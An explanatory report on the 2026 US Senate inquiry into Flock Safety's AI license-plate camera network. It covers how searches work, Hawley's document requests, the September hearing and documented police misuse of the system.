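# The US Senate's 2026 inquiry into Flock Safety and its network of AI license-plate cameras

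## What are Flock's cameras, and how do police search the network?

At a hearing on September 23, 2026, senators of both parties said Flock Safety's camera network could violate Americans' constitutional right to privacy, News From The States reported in *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say* (2026). Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, had opened an investigation of Flock in August and had invited its chief executive, Garrett Langley, to testify. Langley declined, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

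Flock's main product is an automated license plate reader (ALPR), a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores the time and place. Police had such readers long before Flock existed. Flock added a cheap solar-powered camera that needs no wiring, and a shared database in which customers can search one another's records. The senators were worried about the network formed by the cameras and the database.

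Langley, Paige Todd and Matt Feury, all Georgia Tech alumni, founded the company in Atlanta in 2017 as a side project. They assembled the first cameras by hand around Langley's dining table, and began working on it full time after a local detective told Langley that the product had helped with a break-in case. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) review of records from 35 jurisdictions, found that customers in Washington State included police, sheriffs, school districts and public housing authorities. Homeowners' associations and businesses also buy the cameras. Home Depot, Lowe's and the country's largest chain of shopping malls pass data from their cameras to police.

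Nearly every figure for the network's size comes from Flock. The company told Axios that it has over 120,000 cameras (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). A rival count is discussed later, with the question of who can access the data. Flock Safety's *National LPR Network* page lists more than 20 billion plate reads a month, over 5,000 communities, more than 4,800 connected police agencies and coverage of 49 states. In October 2025 the company advertised 80,000 cameras, so by its own numbers the network grew by half in under a year. Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026, according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). Then some towns cancelled their contracts, growth fell short of expectations, and on December 2 the company cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

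### One car, from photograph to deletion

A typical Flock camera sits on a roadside pole under a small solar panel. Motion triggers it, according to Flock Safety's (2025) description of its Falcon model. It then takes a burst of roughly six to 12 still pictures of each vehicle, according to a ZDNET account excerpted on the blog beSpacific. It photographs every vehicle, whether or not police are looking for it. Under Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), the camera stores the pictures only briefly before sending them, encrypted, to Amazon's cloud servers.

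According to a Flock Safety brochure, AI software in the cloud then picks out the characters on the plate. The software uses machine learning, which means engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules for it. Basic character recognition reports whatever letters and digits it finds. Flock, by contrast, trains its models on the plate designs of all 50 states, including stacked and undersized characters, and retrains them weekly as designs change, according to Langley's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). The software gives each reading a confidence score, which estimates how likely the reading is to be right.

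AI also tags the vehicle itself. Flock Safety's *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-Grade LPR* lists attributes such as make, body type, color, decals, bumper stickers, roof racks and toolboxes, as well as temporary or missing plates. A car with a covered plate therefore still enters the database, but police have to find it by its appearance.

The finished record holds the pictures, the plate number and state, the tags, the date and time, and the camera's location. It does not name anyone, and Flock Safety's *How Flock Protects and Manages Data* emphasizes that the system captures vehicles, not people. That is a fair description of the record, but police can get the driver's likely name with one more query, by looking up the plate's registered owner in state licensing files.

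Flock's servers next compare the plate with hot lists, which are lists of wanted plates, such as those of stolen cars. The large lists come from the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and customers can add their own. One sample alert in Flock's brochure is for a suspended student's pickup truck entering a campus. If the plate and issuing state both match and the confidence score is high enough, the system alerts police that a wanted vehicle has apparently just passed a particular camera. An officer is supposed to check the plate by eye before stopping anyone, but officers have sometimes skipped this check, with bad results.

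Most cars match nothing, but their records stay in the system until the retention period ends. For nine years Flock's default was 30 days. In August 2026 Langley cut it to seven, arguing that police run over 90 percent of searches without a full plate within a week. Detectives can preserve particular records for longer as evidence. Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) explains that the new default covers only new police customers, while existing customers keep whatever period they had. Elsewhere on its website, Flock says that records in most communities are deleted after seven days. Because customers signed up under a 30-day default for nine years, that can be true only if a great many of them have shortened their own settings. Under its policy, Flock uses less than one percent of the images to train its software, after removing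 identifying information.

### One search

An officer must enter a justification, called a search reason, before the system runs a query. One dispatch manual, *Flock Safety* (2024), requires staff to give a reason, a case number and an offense type. Flock Safety's *Offense Type Dropdown* says users choose the offense type from a menu and must write an explanation if they pick "Other". Case numbers have been optional unless a department required them, but Langley has promised to require them from all police customers by the end of 2026, with an emergency bypass that triggers a review afterwards. Officers have entered many vague and false reasons, which a later section examines. In most places, nobody outside the department has to approve the search. Police often search without a warrant, which is a judge's written permission granted on probable cause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a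 digital-rights group, objects to this in *Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPRs)*.

A detective who has a full plate number can run a historical search, which returns every stored sighting of that plate on the cameras the detective can access, with pictures, times and places. Unlike an alert, which gives the current location of a car on a list, a historical search shows where any car has been, including one that nobody suspected of anything when the camera photographed it.

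Police often have only part of a plate number. According to training notes from the City of Orange, officers should type a question mark for a character the caller missed, and adjust the confidence threshold when the caller caught only one or two characters. Lowering the threshold returns more vehicles, including more wrong ones. The notes also include a workaround for colors missing from Flock's menu, such as searching for red with a lower threshold to find an orange car.

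A detective without a plate number can filter by make, color, body type or a roof rack, choosing which cameras and time period to search. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Search Types*, a guide on an activist website, also describes a "convoy" search. UWCHR reports functions that analyze vehicles often appearing near each other, flag repeat visitors to an area, and list vehicles that visited several locations of interest. Unlike a plate search, which starts with a suspect vehicle, these searches start with a place or pattern and pick out vehicles from all those that drove past.

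With the newest search method, Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, an officer types a description in ordinary English instead of using menus, such as "dark SUV with rear bumper damage", and AI looks for matching pictures. Flock quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department who used to get as many as 6,000 hits for one car and now gets three. FreeForm can also search for people, using video cameras rather than the plate readers, and Flock says it does not use facial recognition. Police have searched for people this way at least hundreds of times, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. They looked for a person on a skateboard and for people with tattoos, and some queries mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. The claim about vehicles and not people is therefore true of Flock's plate readers but not of its products as a whole.

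AI reads the plates, tags the vehicles and interprets typed descriptions. Flock also sells police departments a tool that flags unusual search behavior by their own officers. In 2025, before the tool's release, the company described it as AI-based. The rest is ordinary database work: comparing a plate with a hot list, fetching records by plate number, applying the sharing rules and deleting old files. These steps rely on text that AI produced, so if the software misreads an 8 as a B, the hot-list check and every later search will use the wrong plate number.

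An audit log records who ran each search, when, what they searched for and the reason they gave. UWCHR found that the log also records the number of networks and cameras searched. It does not include the results.

### How town cameras become a national network

Flock's customers own the data from their cameras and decide who else may search it. Langley laid out the choices in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). A police department can keep its records to itself or share them with one other department, every agency within a given radius, or its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, which lets police search the cameras of all the other departments that have joined. Departments enroll by ticking one box in the settings, UWCHR notes. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75 percent of its police customers had enrolled, according to the American Civil Liberties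 Union (ACLU). Thousands of local administrators chose to enroll, each for local reasons, but Congress never authorized Flock's network, as Hawley complained to Langley in the letter published with *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026).

National Lookup accepts only a complete plate number, so police can't use it to search the whole country for dark SUVs. They can, however, search by description on any cameras that other departments share with them directly. The police in Arlington, Washington, for example, were sharing their cameras with hundreds of agencies around the country when UWCHR obtained their settings. Distant agencies may therefore be able to search a department's cameras even if that department has never joined National Lookup.

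Flock Safety says in a brochure that private customers, such as shops and homeowners' associations, can give police their records but can never search police records. In 2025, after press reports about immigration and abortion searches, Flock stopped agencies outside California, Illinois and Virginia from searching cameras in those states, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*. Since August 2026 the company has been introducing a filter by offense, so that a city can allow outside searches about stolen cars or murders and refuse those about immigration. Federal agencies have also searched local cameras in several ways, some without the local department's explicit consent.

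### What 20 billion scans a month means for one car

The Federal Highway Administration counts roughly 285 million registered vehicles in the United States. Dividing Flock's monthly reads by that number gives

20,000,000,000 ÷ 285,000,000 ≈ 70.

The average registered vehicle, in other words, passes a Flock camera about 70 times a month, a little more than twice a day. If every customer kept records for 30 days, police could find about 70 sightings of it at any moment; if every customer kept them for seven, about 16. (The figures for cameras and reads at least fit together. Spread over 120,000 cameras, 20 billion reads come to some 5,500 vehicles per camera per day, which is believable for a moderately busy road.)

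Few vehicles are recorded close to the average number of times, because cameras cluster in the towns that buy them. A pickup in a rural county without cameras may go unrecorded for months. If half the country's vehicles never passed a camera, the other half would average 140 reads. Delivery vans and cars that make long commutes through well-covered suburbs would be read far more often than that.

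The average also doesn't show where the reads come from, which matters more for privacy. Seventy reads from one camera at the end of a driver's street show when that driver leaves home and comes back, while seventy reads from 40 cameras across a city can show a workplace, a clinic, a church and a friend's house. Much of the legal argument is about drivers recorded by many cameras across a city.

### Toll cameras, older readers and rival companies

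Richard Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, told the September hearing that the new systems differ from toll plate readers in the number of cameras and the amount of information they gather. A toll camera photographs a car at a known point on a road its driver has chosen to pay for, and the operator needs the picture to send a bill. A Flock camera's records aren't needed for any transaction and are kept in case someone wants them later.

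The contrast with older police readers is less clear. The ACLU of Indiana contrasts Flock with targeted systems that check each plate against a local hot list and discard it if nothing matches. Some readers do work that way, and a network of them would produce alerts but no history. But many police departments were already storing plate records before Flock, and Langley says Flock's 30 days was shorter than the usual practice. If so, an older system might have kept a driver's records for longer, though it would have held far fewer of them, from a handful of expensive cameras. A detective in a distant state would also have had to request them by phone.

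Flock's rivals can do much of this too. Hawley invited the heads of three of them, Motorola Solutions, Axon and Verkada, along with Langley, and none of them testified. Motorola comes closest to Flock's model. Motorola Solutions' *VehicleManager 8.0 User Guide* describes a cloud platform that stores plate records, analyzes them and sends alerts. The company also owns Digital Recognition Network, which gathers scans from cameras on private vehicles, such as those of repossession agents. Motorola's data therefore come partly from cars that drive through parking lots and side streets, while Flock relies mainly on cameras on fixed poles. Axon, better known for Tasers and body cameras, built plate reading into the dashboard cameras of patrol cars, which record plates wherever officers drive, and has more recently moved into fixed roadside cameras. Verkada sells cameras with plate reading to businesses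 and public bodies, but a spokesperson told Roll Call that it has no national network and that customers can reach only the data in their own systems.

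## What did Hawley ask of Flock, and what happened at the September hearing?

Hawley opened his inquiry on August 26, 2026, by writing to Langley to demand documents within 13 days. He wrote as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which had held a hearing earlier that month on companies that use personal data to set each customer's price. Until then, Flock had mostly answered to town councils and activists. *Senate Republican investigates Flock cameras* (Solender, 2026) called the inquiry the highest level of backlash the company had yet faced.

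In the letter, Senator Josh Hawley complained that police employees in Missouri and Milwaukee had run searches for personal reasons, that police had jailed an innocent Florida woman, and that departments in California had found large numbers of false alerts. He also worried that Flock might sell drivers' data. He gave no example of this, but reasoned from Flock's valuation, which he said brings "enormous pressure to find new commercial applications". The other complaints came from press reports, so the subcommittee had no evidence at this stage beyond what the press had published.

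Hawley also did not accuse Flock of a crime. Two days later, he wrote in *Why I Am Investigating Flock* that he did not know whether the company had broken the law. He complained that Congress had written no rules for data from national camera networks, and that nobody had settled whether older statutes cover it. He argued that, in practice, drivers' only protection was one company's internal policies. A Senate subcommittee can gather facts, embarrass people and prepare legislation, but it cannot convict anyone.

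Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told Solender that the company would be "responding directly to the questions raised" and looked forward to explaining its safeguards and how police use the product.

On September 3 Hawley announced that he had also written to the heads of Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon, with a deadline of September 16. He told them that Flock "does not stand alone in this industry", according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026). Hawley had reason to ask whether these companies' systems allow the same misuse and errors, since they sell similar products, but every case he cited in the letters involved Flock.

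### Twenty-two requests

Hawley (2026) attached ten written questions and twelve document requests to the Axon letter. Solender's summary of what Hawley wanted from Flock covers the same subjects as the twelve requests, so the Axon text is a good guide to what Langley received. The Axon requests cover material going back to January 1, 2021, and their definition of "document" includes Slack channels, disappearing Signal messages, board minutes and source code. Two weeks is very little time to collect nearly six years of such material, and even a company that meant to cooperate fully would probably have asked for longer.

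Hawley asked several questions about who can search. He asked on what terms a customer can search a whole state or the whole country, and whether Flock turns that ability on by default. He requested the company's policies on sharing with federal agencies, foreign governments and data brokers. He also asked how a police department gets access, and for any records of Flock waiving its requirements for training or vetting.

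Hawley asked what an officer must type to justify a search, whether the system checks the entry against any outside record, and whether the search still runs if the officer leaves the field blank or types "investigation". The Milwaukee officer allegedly entered that word each time he looked up his girlfriend's car.

Hawley asked each company to count its confirmed cases of misuse by year and to state whether the company, the customer or an outsider first noticed each one. The second part may be the most useful question in the annex. Flock relies on the audit log to defend its system, but a log deters misuse only if somebody reads it. In the Milwaukee case, Hawley wrote, the officer was discovered because a private citizen looked up his own plate on a public website. If outsiders found most of the known cases, the true number is probably much higher, since few drivers check.

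On accuracy, he wanted the measured rate for "a complete and correctly attributed vehicle identification". The wording closes off an easy way to give a flattering answer. A company could truthfully report that its software reads 99 percent of characters correctly. But if errors strike characters independently, the chance of getting a whole seven-character plate right is

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93,

so about one plate in 14 would come out wrong. Hawley also asked how often alerts turn out to be mistaken, and for all documents about any stop or arrest of a person whom police had misidentified.

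Hawley asked for every change to the default retention period since 2021, the reason for each, and the number of customers who keep records longer than the default. That number would show whether most communities delete after seven days, as Flock says. He also asked what happens to "derived data", such as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an AI model makes to represent what is in an image. Software can use embeddings to find similar images, and a company could still hold them after deleting the photographs on schedule.

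In a separate request about camera placement, Hawley asked for the companies' communications with local officials about whether the public had to approve the cameras, along with any model ordinances and templates for public notices. Many residents learned of the cameras only after they were installed, and these documents could show whether the vendor had advised officials that they didn't need public approval.

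Hawley's security requests cover stolen passwords, exposed camera feeds, the results of penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break in) and access by contractors outside the United States. He asked whether the companies had always required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). He also asked whether they had ever taken in or tested data from a security breach.

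The last group of requests is about money. Hawley requested contracts, price lists, records of free or discounted equipment, and documents on any help the companies gave police in winning grants. He also asked for the names of investors holding more than five percent, and for figures on lobbying and political contributions. These records would help explain how a network that Congress never authorized spread so fast, and how much federal money paid for it.

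It is not publicly known what Flock supplied by its September 8 deadline. Lewbel promised a response, but neither Flock nor Hawley appears to have published any answers since. Verkada said in September that it was providing information to the subcommittee, but did not say what that information was.

### An invitation, not a subpoena

On September 18 Hawley announced a hearing titled "Always Watching: Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network" for the following Wednesday. He asked four chief executives to testify: Langley, Rick Smith of Axon, Greg Brown of Motorola Solutions and Filip Kaliszan of Verkada.

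Hawley invited the four to testify, although some coverage made testifying sound compulsory. Fox News' *Flock CEO, tech rivals called to testify before senators* (2026) did so in its headline, but its text says the four had "been invited". Roll Call's *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026) and Ledonne's *Sen. Josh Hawley invites Flock surveillance company CEOs to testify* (2026) also describe an invitation, and Hawley used the same word at the hearing. The stronger language probably carried over from his August letter, which did demand documents.

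A person who declines an invitation from Congress faces only bad publicity. A subpoena is an order to appear or hand over documents, and anyone who defies one can be charged with contempt of Congress, a federal crime that carries up to a year in jail. Hawley's letter demanding documents, which Solender called "just a request", was firm in tone but had no more legal force than the invitation.

The Senate's standing rules let committees and subcommittees issue subpoenas, but a chairman can't always do so alone. According to Solender, Hawley would have needed the consent of the subcommittee's Democratic leadership, which in practice means Durbin. Solender thought this "not out of the question" because members of both parties shared the concern. The full Judiciary Committee can also authorize subpoenas by majority vote, as it did in November 2023 over Republican objections.

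No subpoena to any of the four companies appears to have followed by early December 2026. Committees don't have to announce every subpoena, but Hawley had publicized each earlier step of the inquiry and would have had little reason to keep a subpoena quiet.

None of the executives came. Verkada told Roll Call on the day of the announcement that Kaliszan could not attend. The other three companies did not answer its questions about the invitation. Hawley made the invitation public only five days before the hearing, with a weekend in between, so a chief executive might have had an ordinary scheduling conflict. That explanation is weaker because the companies neither gave it nor sent anyone else.

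### September 23

Press accounts name five witnesses: Lindsey Isaacs, the Florida woman whom police wrongly arrested after a fatal crash; Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona; Alasdair Whitney, legislative counsel at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian public-interest law firm; Chad Marlow, senior policy counsel at the ACLU; and Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer with a YouTube channel about surveillance cameras.

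Teeple was the only police officer among them, and a recent Flock customer. On August 5 he told county leaders that concerns about the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, outweighed any benefit from the cameras, according to Weiss (2026) in *Pinal County scraps Flock camera contract over 'serious Fourth Amendment concerns'*. The sheriff's department decided not to renew the contract, as Cree (2026) reported in *Pinal County cancels Flock Safety contract over privacy*, although headlines said the county had scrapped or canceled it. Other places in Arizona had already dropped the company.

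At the hearing, Teeple described how he had fallen out with Flock. Residents had told him they were worried that the cameras' pictures could identify people. He said that when he raised this with the company, it dismissed the concern and told him the pictures weren't sharp enough to identify anyone. *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that he told the senators he could recognize people in some of them. He accused Flock of disinformation and dishonesty, and said it would not give him answers.

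This bears on Flock's claim that its plate readers capture vehicles and not people. Teeple was talking about a person looking at a photograph, not about facial recognition software, but looking may be all a detective needs to do to find out who was in a car. This is one customer's account of a private dispute, and Flock did not respond when Figueroa asked for comment, though seeing the pictures would settle most of the question.

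Teeple also did not dispute how well the cameras work. Blasius (2026) reported in *Pinal County sheriff* that two weeks after Teeple announced he was leaving Flock, he called the cameras "instrumental" in finding the suspect in a hit-and-run that had injured a boy. He gave up a tool he believed was catching criminals, which makes him harder to dismiss than a witness who had never used it. Still, one sheriff's view is little evidence of what the thousands of other agencies on the network think.

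Hawley spent part of the hearing on who oversees the police. He criticized the manufacturers for leaving it to their customers to find wrongdoing, according to Robles (2026), in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*. The criticism applies to Flock because each department owns its data and sets its own rules, so the department whose officer misuses the system is usually also the one responsible for noticing. The company would answer that it sells tools to flag odd searches and that a vendor should not supervise a police force, but no one was at the hearing to make that argument.

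Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether police could use the cameras to track women in states with strict abortion laws. Marlow said it would be easy. Hawley agreed with Booker and added an example from his own side of politics, asking how hard it would be to compile a list of people who attend gun shows. This would be technically easy with a camera near the entrance and a search by place and time. Hawley said the temptation to use so much available data would be "absolutely incredible, if not irresistible".

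Marlow replied that abortion patients and gun owners belong to the same community when it comes to mass surveillance, and that once someone builds the means of control, "at some point someone's going to use it". His prediction can't be checked, and the exchange as reported included no example of police compiling a list of gun owners. The concern about abortion patients was less hypothetical, since Flock had already restricted access to cameras in some states in response to press reports of a search connected with an abortion.

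Whitney's firm had just released a revised model law that would, in most cases, require officials to get a warrant before looking at historical location data. It would also limit how long agencies keep the data, how they share it and what they may do with live information. Whitney told the senators that Congress could make federal police funding conditional on states and towns adopting similar limits. He called the warrant requirement "the bare minimum" and said that none of the restrictions would stop police from finding a stolen car or a missing child.

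Whitney's assurance is easy to believe for stolen cars, because a hot-list alert shows where the car is now and doesn't depend on its past locations. A missing child is a harder case because police may want to know at once which cars left a neighborhood in the past hour. That is a historical search, so whether the assurance holds there depends largely on how the model law treats emergencies.

Jordan argued that Flock does not store its data securely enough, though he said the company seemed to have begun taking the problem more seriously. He asked for a rule requiring companies that sell surveillance systems to governments to submit to independent security tests and inspections. He also asked for a federal privacy law comparable to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts what organizations may do with personal data of any kind. The testing rule is narrow enough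 that Congress could attach it to a grant program, while the privacy law would be a far larger undertaking and would reach well beyond cameras.

Durbin's tone was more measured than Hawley's, but the two were close on the need for federal rules. Durbin thought privacy and security could be balanced and that "Congress needs to lead the way" in finding that balance.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, came closest to defending the cameras. She said she had seen them save people in danger in her state, but had also seen cases of abuse there. Earlier that week, she and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, had written to the Justice Department about misuse of plate-reader data, asking it to pair funding for the technology with oversight.

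### The empty chairs

Dragu (2026) pointed out in *Surveillance CEOs Skip Flock Hearing As Opponents Push for Restrictions* that no advocate for Flock showed up. The hearing was therefore one-sided, and the testimony should be read with that in mind. Nobody with inside knowledge contested Teeple's account or Jordan's criticism. Flock says its cameras have aided roughly a million investigations and helped find around 10,000 missing people, but senators had nobody to ask how it arrived at those figures.

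The week before, FBI director Kash Patel had defended plate readers at a separate Judiciary Committee hearing. He said that local jurisdictions put up the cameras, and that the cameras record "basically publicly available information", in which nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy. He also said the FBI gets the data case by case and has no standing access. His examples of its use included the investigation of a shooting at Brown University. Patel was speaking for the FBI and could not have told the senators how many of Flock's customers had misused its system.

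Langley's absence probably hurt Flock somewhat. It made headlines, and he missed a chance to correct errors of fact. But if he had attended, senators of both parties would have questioned him in the same room as Isaacs and Teeple, with Hawley's document requests in front of them. Many company lawyers would have advised him to answer in writing.

In the week before the hearing, Adam Schiff of California and Ron Wyden, both Democrats, also wrote to Langley to ask what Flock was doing to "prevent system misuse of any kind". Neither Hawley's questions nor theirs were backed by a subpoena.

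### Since the hearing

As of early December, the subcommittee does not appear to have issued a report or held a second hearing. Hawley's most concrete step since September is a bill, one of several before Congress.

Flock has meanwhile moved some way toward its critics. In August, Langley announced shorter retention and mandatory case numbers. *Facing backlash, Flock calls for state rules on its cameras* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that in November the company said it expected an onslaught of state bills in 2027 and agreed that the technology needs further guardrails. Flock promised more safeguards when it cut its staff in December. The timing suggests that pressure worked, though it can't show how much came from Hawley and how much from towns canceling their contracts. State rules would also suit Flock in one respect, because a legislature can regulate the cameras in its own state, but only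 Congress can set a single standard for a network that covers 49 states.

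## How do officers justify their searches, and how often is the reason missing or false?

In August, Hawley asked Flock what an officer must type to justify a search, and whether the search still runs if the officer leaves the reason blank. Logs that police departments have released under public-records laws show that officers have searched tens of thousands of cameras after typing "idk", a row of random letters or, in some cases, apparently nothing.

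Until late 2025, officers typed the reason for a search into an open text box. Maass and Alajaji (2025) noted in *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* that officers usually entered only a few words, or just one. Flock then replaced the box with a menu of offenses based on the FBI's crime-reporting categories, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason*.

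A sergeant reviewing the audit log can't tell whether a search was legitimate from the reason "investigation" alone, because a detective looking for a murder suspect and an officer looking for an ex-girlfriend might both enter it. The sergeant needs to know whether there was a case, whether the officer was working on it, and what the plate had to do with it. With a case number, the sergeant can check the case file. Without one, the sergeant can only ask the officer, who may have forgotten one search among hundreds, or may lie.

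Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, ran more than 15,000 searches in 2025, according to *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches* (Lennon, 2026). Officers gave reasons such as "inv", single letters, a period and "mnl;k". Most searches in five years of records had no case number or call number. If checking one search properly took ten minutes, checking a year's worth would take 2,500 hours, which is more than one full-time job. A department could feasibly check a random one in 50, which would take about 50 hours.

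Few departments seem to have wanted to review their search logs. Reviewers typically open them only after a complaint or during an internal investigation, according to TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras*. Journalists and residents can read the logs only if the department agrees to release them.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Koebler (2026) reports in *Cops Search Thousands of Flock Cameras for Reasons of ‘LMAO’* that government intelligence centers advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, after reporters used the logs to expose searches for immigrants, protesters and a woman who had had an abortion. So an officer who enters only "investigation" may be lazy, hiding something or following that advice.

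### "LMAO", "idk" and "TBD"

The best-known evidence on bad search reasons is an EFF analysis, *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), published on September 14, nine days before the Senate hearing. It describes a Goshen police officer who searched 82,413 cameras in May 2025 and gave the reason "idk". That July, an officer in the Lake County, Indiana, sheriff's department searched for a plate on more than 19,000 cameras in 1,558 cities and towns and gave the reason "LMAO". *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Oklahoma officer entered random characters as the reason and searched over 83,000 cameras.

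EFF found dozens of jokes and strings of gibberish among the reasons in audit logs from police departments in dozens of jurisdictions. Koebler dates these entries from 2023 to late 2025, when Flock introduced the menu, but TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* says they continued into 2026. Vague or missing reasons were far more common. According to Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities* (2026), officers at over 30 agencies entered "TBD" as the reason for more than 6,300 searches, and "investigation", "test" or nothing for thousands more.

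EFF had earlier collected logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, according to Maass's article on protest searches. If every "TBD" search came from that collection, they would make up about one in 1,900 of its searches. Jokes are rarer still, so police do not mostly treat the search box as a joke, despite the impression the headlines may give.

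The share of searches without a usable reason depends mostly on how one counts words like "investigation", and nobody appears to have published a national figure. The best local figure comes from Norfolk, Virginia, where the Institute for Justice is suing over the cameras and obtained two years of records. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. Only "stolen" indicates a crime, and without a case number nobody can check which car it refers to. Norfolk is one city, but together with Fall River it suggests that officers in at least some departments routinely enter reasons nobody can check.

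The logs have other weaknesses as evidence. EFF could study only departments that handed over their records, and some of those redact fields before releasing them. An empty reason in a released log may mean that the officer typed nothing or that a clerk removed the entry. H.C. van Pelt, who writes for HaveIBeenFlocked, also warns that the logs contain apparent duplicates. A nationwide search can appear in the logs of many of the departments whose cameras it covered, so adding up logs from several cities can count the same search more than once.

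A silly reason also doesn't prove that the search was improper. One officer wrote "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone", which suggests there really was a robbery. "TBD" could be an honest entry in the first minutes of an emergency, before anyone has assigned a case number. Officers accused of stalking had good reason to enter something unremarkable. Tech Times UK reported that a Florida officer allegedly tracked an estranged wife 717 times, using fake felony charges as cover. The jokes are better evidence of poor supervision than of improper searches. An officer who types "LMAO" into an official record presumably doesn't expect a supervisor to read it, and in Norfolk one officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la" without anybody noticing.

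When EFF asked departments about the entries, some said they would investigate. Others had "counseled" the officers who wrote "hehe" and "idk". The officer who wrote "idiot" was not investigated because the department learned of the entry after the police union contract's 90-day deadline for opening an investigation. Landymore wrote that few of the officers, if any, faced meaningful discipline.

A reason can be clear but still inadequate. Maass and Alajaji found that officers looking into demonstrations often typed just "protest". They acknowledge that some of those searches may have concerned a real crime, but the entry doesn't name one, and a reviewer looking only for missing or false reasons could pass them all. After analyzing millions of searches, EFF concluded that agencies use the network "for virtually any whim". EFF is a campaign group, and its description can't be true of most searches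 for stolen cars.

### Officers who looked up people they knew

In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly searched his girlfriend's plate 124 times and a former boyfriend's 55 times, typing "investigation" as the reason each time. Each entry looked ordinary on its own, but sorting the log by plate number would have quickly exposed the pattern. Apparently nobody in the department did this before a citizen came across the searches on a public website.

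Harwell, MacMillan and Schaffer (2026) found similar cases in police and court records for their Washington Post article, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*. They counted at least 50 officers who had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers and other systems, and 46 of the cases involved Flock's system. Many of the officers had allegedly been following women they knew, often former partners.

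The Post's main example is Michael Steffman, police chief of a small town near Atlanta. Marci Bakely, his former girlfriend, couldn't understand how he knew when she was at the doctor's or buying groceries. She put up cameras around her house and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. When she pressed him, he told her by text that he was using Flock. The Institute for Justice says there were roughly 600 searches for her and her teenage daughter.

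In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts. He allegedly ran over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, according to the Institute for Justice. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office fired a deputy after determining that he had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. She told investigators that she knew about the searches, so they may be less sinister than they appear. The office acted only after a reporter asked about the searches.

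According to the Institute for Justice, TCPalm journalists noticed odd patterns in audit data from the sheriff in Pinellas County, Florida, and police later arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

In St. Charles County, in Hawley's home state of Missouri, a civilian employee resigned during an investigation into allegedly "egregious" personal searches. People other than sworn officers can have access. On September 23, the day of Hawley's hearing, authorities arrested five Indianapolis officers over alleged misuse of plate searches. In August, the Indianapolis department had suspended an officer and recommended firing them after an internal investigation found that the officer had run searches for "personal reasons". The Institute for Justice does not specify whose cameras that officer used.

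Some of the people searching no longer worked for the police. *Cops left the force. They kept tracking people* (MacMillan, Harwell and Schaffer, 2026) reported that Andrae Wright kept a working Flock login after leaving the sheriff's office in Effingham County, Georgia, in 2021. He searched more than 60 times over the next five years, often for a vanity plate bearing his wife's middle name. Police arrested him in July 2026 after a tip and charged him with stalking her. A spokesman for the sheriff's office said it had not regularly audited who had access but now plans to. The Post found at least 11 cases in which officials had discovered unauthorized users.

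Nearly all of these claims are accusations or employers' findings, and the accounts of the cases mention no convictions. An indictment means that a grand jury found enough evidence for a trial. A firing means that a department concluded the officer had committed misconduct, usually on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court applies. A resignation during an investigation may leave the facts unsettled. The number of searches is usually the best-established fact because it comes from the log, but a court would have to decide the officer's purpose.

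### How common is misuse?

Published counts of misuse rose quickly in 2026. In April, Ingraham (2026) listed at least 14 cases of romantic stalking for the Institute for Justice in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. By June, TechSpot's *Flock AI cameras allegedly used by police to stalk ex-girlfriends and partners* counted at least 18 officers arrested, fired or under investigation. The Post had 50 at the start of August. By early September, the Institute for Justice's database of all kinds of plate-reader abuse had 197 entries.

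These counts measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. The database includes camera errors that led police to stop innocent drivers, an unexplained camera in Utah, and a Georgia deputy who was demoted for looking himself up. It often gives each officer a separate entry, so the five officers whom Albany, Georgia, fired and arrested in July account for five entries. The institute campaigns against the cameras and is suing two cities over them, though it links each entry to an original source. The total of 197 is too high as a count of officers known to have spied on people they knew, and it leaves out everyone who was never caught.

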